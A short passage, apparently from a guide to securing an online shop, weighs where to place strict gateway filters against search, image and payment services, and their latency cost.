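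Customers search for almost anything, so a strict filter in front of the search service would block many honest searches to protect a catalogue that anyone can read. A passive monitor can still detect a sudden flood of strange searches. The picture store needs even less checking, because the pictures are public and a page with 40 of them would send 40 requests through a gateway. A network rule should still prevent both services from opening connections to the rest of the shop, so that an intruder who captured one could not use it to reach other systems there.

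An order still crosses a gateway eight times in this layout, which adds about 16 milliseconds. If the shop can maintain only one strict filter, that filter should go in front of the payment service, because the specification for a charge is five lines long and a single bad message can cost thousands of pounds.
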